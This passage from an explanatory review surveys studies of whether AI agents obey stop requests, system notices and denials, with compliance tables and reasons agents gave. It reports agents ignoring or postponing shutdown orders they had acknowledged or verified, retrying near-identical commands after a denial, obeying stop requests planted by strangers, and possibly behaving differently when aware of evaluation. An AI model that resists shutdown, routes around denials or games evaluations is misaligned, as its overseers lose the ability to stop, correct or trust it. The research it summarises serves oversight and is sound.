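| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

(All figures are for Terminal-Bench. The runs without a signature tested each task and request at one point instead of ten.)

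Claude Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the unsigned stop requests but none of the signed ones, and it almost never obeyed a planted request. This suggests that uncertainty about the sender explains the ignored requests better than a drive to finish the task does. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually obeyed real requests, but it also obeyed most of the planted ones. An agent that rarely ignores stop requests is therefore not necessarily under its owner's control, since a stranger may be able to stop it just as easily.

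#### Why the agents said they carried on

Biyani and colleagues had another model classify the reasons agents gave for not stopping. On Terminal-Bench, agents called the request suspicious in 39 per cent of non-compliant responses and prioritised the task in 22 per cent. On SWE-chat, they prioritised the task in 26 per cent, and in 19 per cent they agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone, which looks like a mistake. On SWE-bench, they gave no reason in about half.

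Some responses are clearly misreadings. After a warning that the budget was nearly spent and an order to stop, Kimi wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget." Others look like persistence, as in one run where Kimi confirmed that a shutdown request was genuine, then postponed the shutdown because it hadn't yet submitted a finished fix.

The signature can rule out doubt about the sender in some cases. On SWE-chat, 61 per cent of the non-compliant responses came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine. These responses were less than 1 per cent of all SWE-chat tests, but they show that authentication doesn't guarantee obedience. Stated reasons are weaker evidence, because a model's explanation may not reflect what caused its behaviour.

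In the main tests, agents were most compliant on all three datasets when the message said that the requesting team had cancelled the task and wouldn't use the changes. This may mean that agents persist because someone needs the work done, a reason that disappears after a cancellation. If they were protecting their goal, they should object to a cancellation at least as much as to a pause. The requests differed in other ways too, so this is only suggestive.

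Biyani and colleagues point out that their method can't detect resistance that happens before a request. An agent that manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop would get a perfect score. Each test also recorded only the agent's immediate response, and the benchmark tests did not execute the agent's commands.

### When the system itself objects

An owner's veto may reach an agent as a notice on the system it is using instead of a message from the owner. Munirathinam tested how agents respond to such notices. In the simplest case, an agent had to check the free disk space on a server. Its password worked, but the server displayed a notice that automated access was prohibited and that AI agents should disconnect.

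Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini withdrew in all 20 of their trials, GPT-4o in 15 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 11. Llama 3.3 70B mostly failed to connect or produced garbled output, so its results are little evidence about obedience. In an earlier test, GPT-4o went ahead in four of five trials when its instructions said that the server's owner had authorised the check. Going ahead may well be the right choice in that case, because the notice could not reflect the owner's permission.

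Munirathinam also tested stop orders in the middle of a longer job, a check of the server's disk, memory and processor use. After its first or second command, the agent received a message to halt. The message appeared at the end of a command's output in half of the trials and in the conversation in the other half. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did not stop in any of the 40 runs. The agents never mentioned the message when it was in the command output, and when it was in the conversation, they acknowledged it every time but still ran the remaining commands.

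Agents that kept working when the message was in the command output may not have noticed it, but that can't explain the runs in which agents acknowledged the order. The runs with an acknowledgement are among the clearest examples of persistence in these studies. However, they come from old models, and the behaviour isn't universal. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs even with the message in the command output.

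Munirathinam counts it as a success when an agent obeys a message in command output, whereas Biyani and colleagues count obeying one planted in a file as a failure. The two messages can look much alike to the agent. Training an agent to ignore instructions in the data it reads protects it from attackers, but the agent would also ignore a genuine veto that arrived that way. An owner should therefore send vetoes through a channel that outsiders can't write to.

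The results also suggest that whether an agent obeys a refusal at the start poorly predicts whether it will obey one later. GPT-4o-mini always withdrew at the start but never stopped midway, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was more obedient midway than at the start.

In another test with six models, Munirathinam compared two ways of stopping an agent: asking it to stop, and using a program that ended its run as soon as the halt message appeared. The agents stopped when asked in 28 of 120 runs, 20 of them Gemini's. The program stopped all 120, as its design guaranteed. This supports enforcing vetoes from outside the agent, provided the agent can't act outside the loop the program controls.

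An agent can respect a refusal by stopping altogether or by looking for a permitted way to finish the job. Lian, Tsai and colleagues (2026) found in *From Denial to Detour* that agents switch to another tool less often after a denial than after a technical fault, though some still switch after a denial.

### What developers report

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes two tests that begin just after something has blocked the agent. In the first, another model has denied a command and told the agent not to try anything similar. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get past the denial in 5 per cent of runs, usually by retrying much the same command, and GPT-6 Astra never did. In the second, the agent meets a barrier in its environment, such as an "access denied" error. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64 per cent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19 per cent.

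Retrying a similar command is the closest behavior here to replacing a vetoed "heat the pan" with "warm the skillet". GPT-5.6 Sol had a much lower rate after an explicit denial, which fits the view that clear refusals work better, but the two tests also used different tasks. OpenAI ran both tests without its usual safeguards, and most of the barriers were low-stakes.

The improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra is large but hard to interpret, because the models may have been aware that they were being tested. In separate tests by Apollo Research, 41 to 51 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's samples included reasoning that it might be under evaluation, depending on how much reasoning it did. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way.

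Reports from actual use avoid some of this problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring of internal use found the model working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of completions. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to complete the user's task in these cases, not pursuing an independent goal. This figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's 5 per cent, because it is a share of all completions, including the great majority in which nothing blocked the model. It also leaves out any cases the monitoring missed.

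OpenAI similarly says its own programming agents misbehave mostly because they are too persistent in trying to finish a task and interpret the user's permission too broadly. Both companies are judging their own products, but the independent tests suggest the same explanation.

### Assigned tasks and self-chosen goals

A self-directed agent built on one of these models could inherit the model's persistence. If the kitchen robot has already started heating the pan when its goal is vetoed, it may finish before it responds, regardless of the reward used to train its goal proposer. This is another reason to check goals before the robot starts.

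In other ways, a veto on a self-chosen goal should be easier to accept than a shutdown order during an assigned task. Nobody asked the robot to heat the pan, so the veto doesn't conflict with an instruction. The robot can also move on to another goal, whereas Palisade's models had no permitted way to finish their task. If conflicting instructions cause most of the resistance in these tests, vetoes on self-chosen goals should meet less of it, but if agents tend to complete whatever they have begun, it should make little difference who chose the goal.

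Biyani and colleagues suggest using their method on models that have chosen their own goals, which would help separate these possibilities. Prompting an ordinary model to choose a goal would still test only persistence, because the model would gain no reward by keeping it. The models in these studies also weren't learning during the tests, so they couldn't discover a way past a stop order through trial and reward, as the Atari agents did with their learned blocker.
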